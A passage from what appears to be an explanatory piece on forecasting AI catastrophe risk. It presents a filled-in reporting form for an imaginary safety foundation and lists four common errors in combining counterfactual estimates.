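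*The Economics of p(doom)* addresses a related question with a different comparison, between a future with risky AI and one in which people pay a share of their consumption every year, forever, to make catastrophe impossible. The result is the most that people should pay to remove all of the risk. No programme on offer would do that, and one that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

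### A reporting form and some common errors

The three-period example and its extensions gave 29.5% in three different cases: frozen effort, the square-root response to faster progress, and the late law over four periods. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which case it came from. The short form below prevents most of this confusion. It is filled in for an imaginary foundation that supplies a fifth of all safety effort.

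| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the foundation should leave the field at the end of 2026 |
| Outcome and period | Catastrophe in 2027–32, in three two-year periods |
| Capability | 1, 2 and 4, whether or not the foundation leaves |
| Effort, with its unit | Full-time safety researchers, in multiples of the 2027–28 total |
| What changes | The foundation's researchers leave, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is |
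| What may respond | Other funders replace half of them; total effort otherwise follows the square root of capability |
| Result | 21.7% if it leaves, 19.8% if it stays: a difference of 1.9 points |
| Range | 0 points if others replace everyone, 4.3 if they replace nobody |
| Weakest assumption | The replacement of half, which comes from studies of other charities |

The foundation could still misuse the result. Four errors are especially easy to make:

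- **Combining figures from different counterfactuals.** Against the freeze, a 10% addition to effort is worth 2.3 points. Subtracting this from the 19.8% forecast gives 17.5%, but the correct figure, if nobody cuts back, is 18.2%.
- **Quoting a freeze as a forecast.** A newspaper that reports a 29.5% chance of catastrophe and leaves out "if effort stays at 1" overstates the forecast by about half.
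- **Counting the response twice.** A forecaster who starts from 19.8% and takes off another 9.7 points because "people will react" gets 10.1%. The 19.8% already includes that reaction.
- **Adding up separate withdrawals.** If five foundations each supply a fifth of all effort, each one's departure alone adds 4.3 points when nobody replaces it, or 21.5 points in total. If all five leave, effort falls to zero, and in this example catastrophe is certain.
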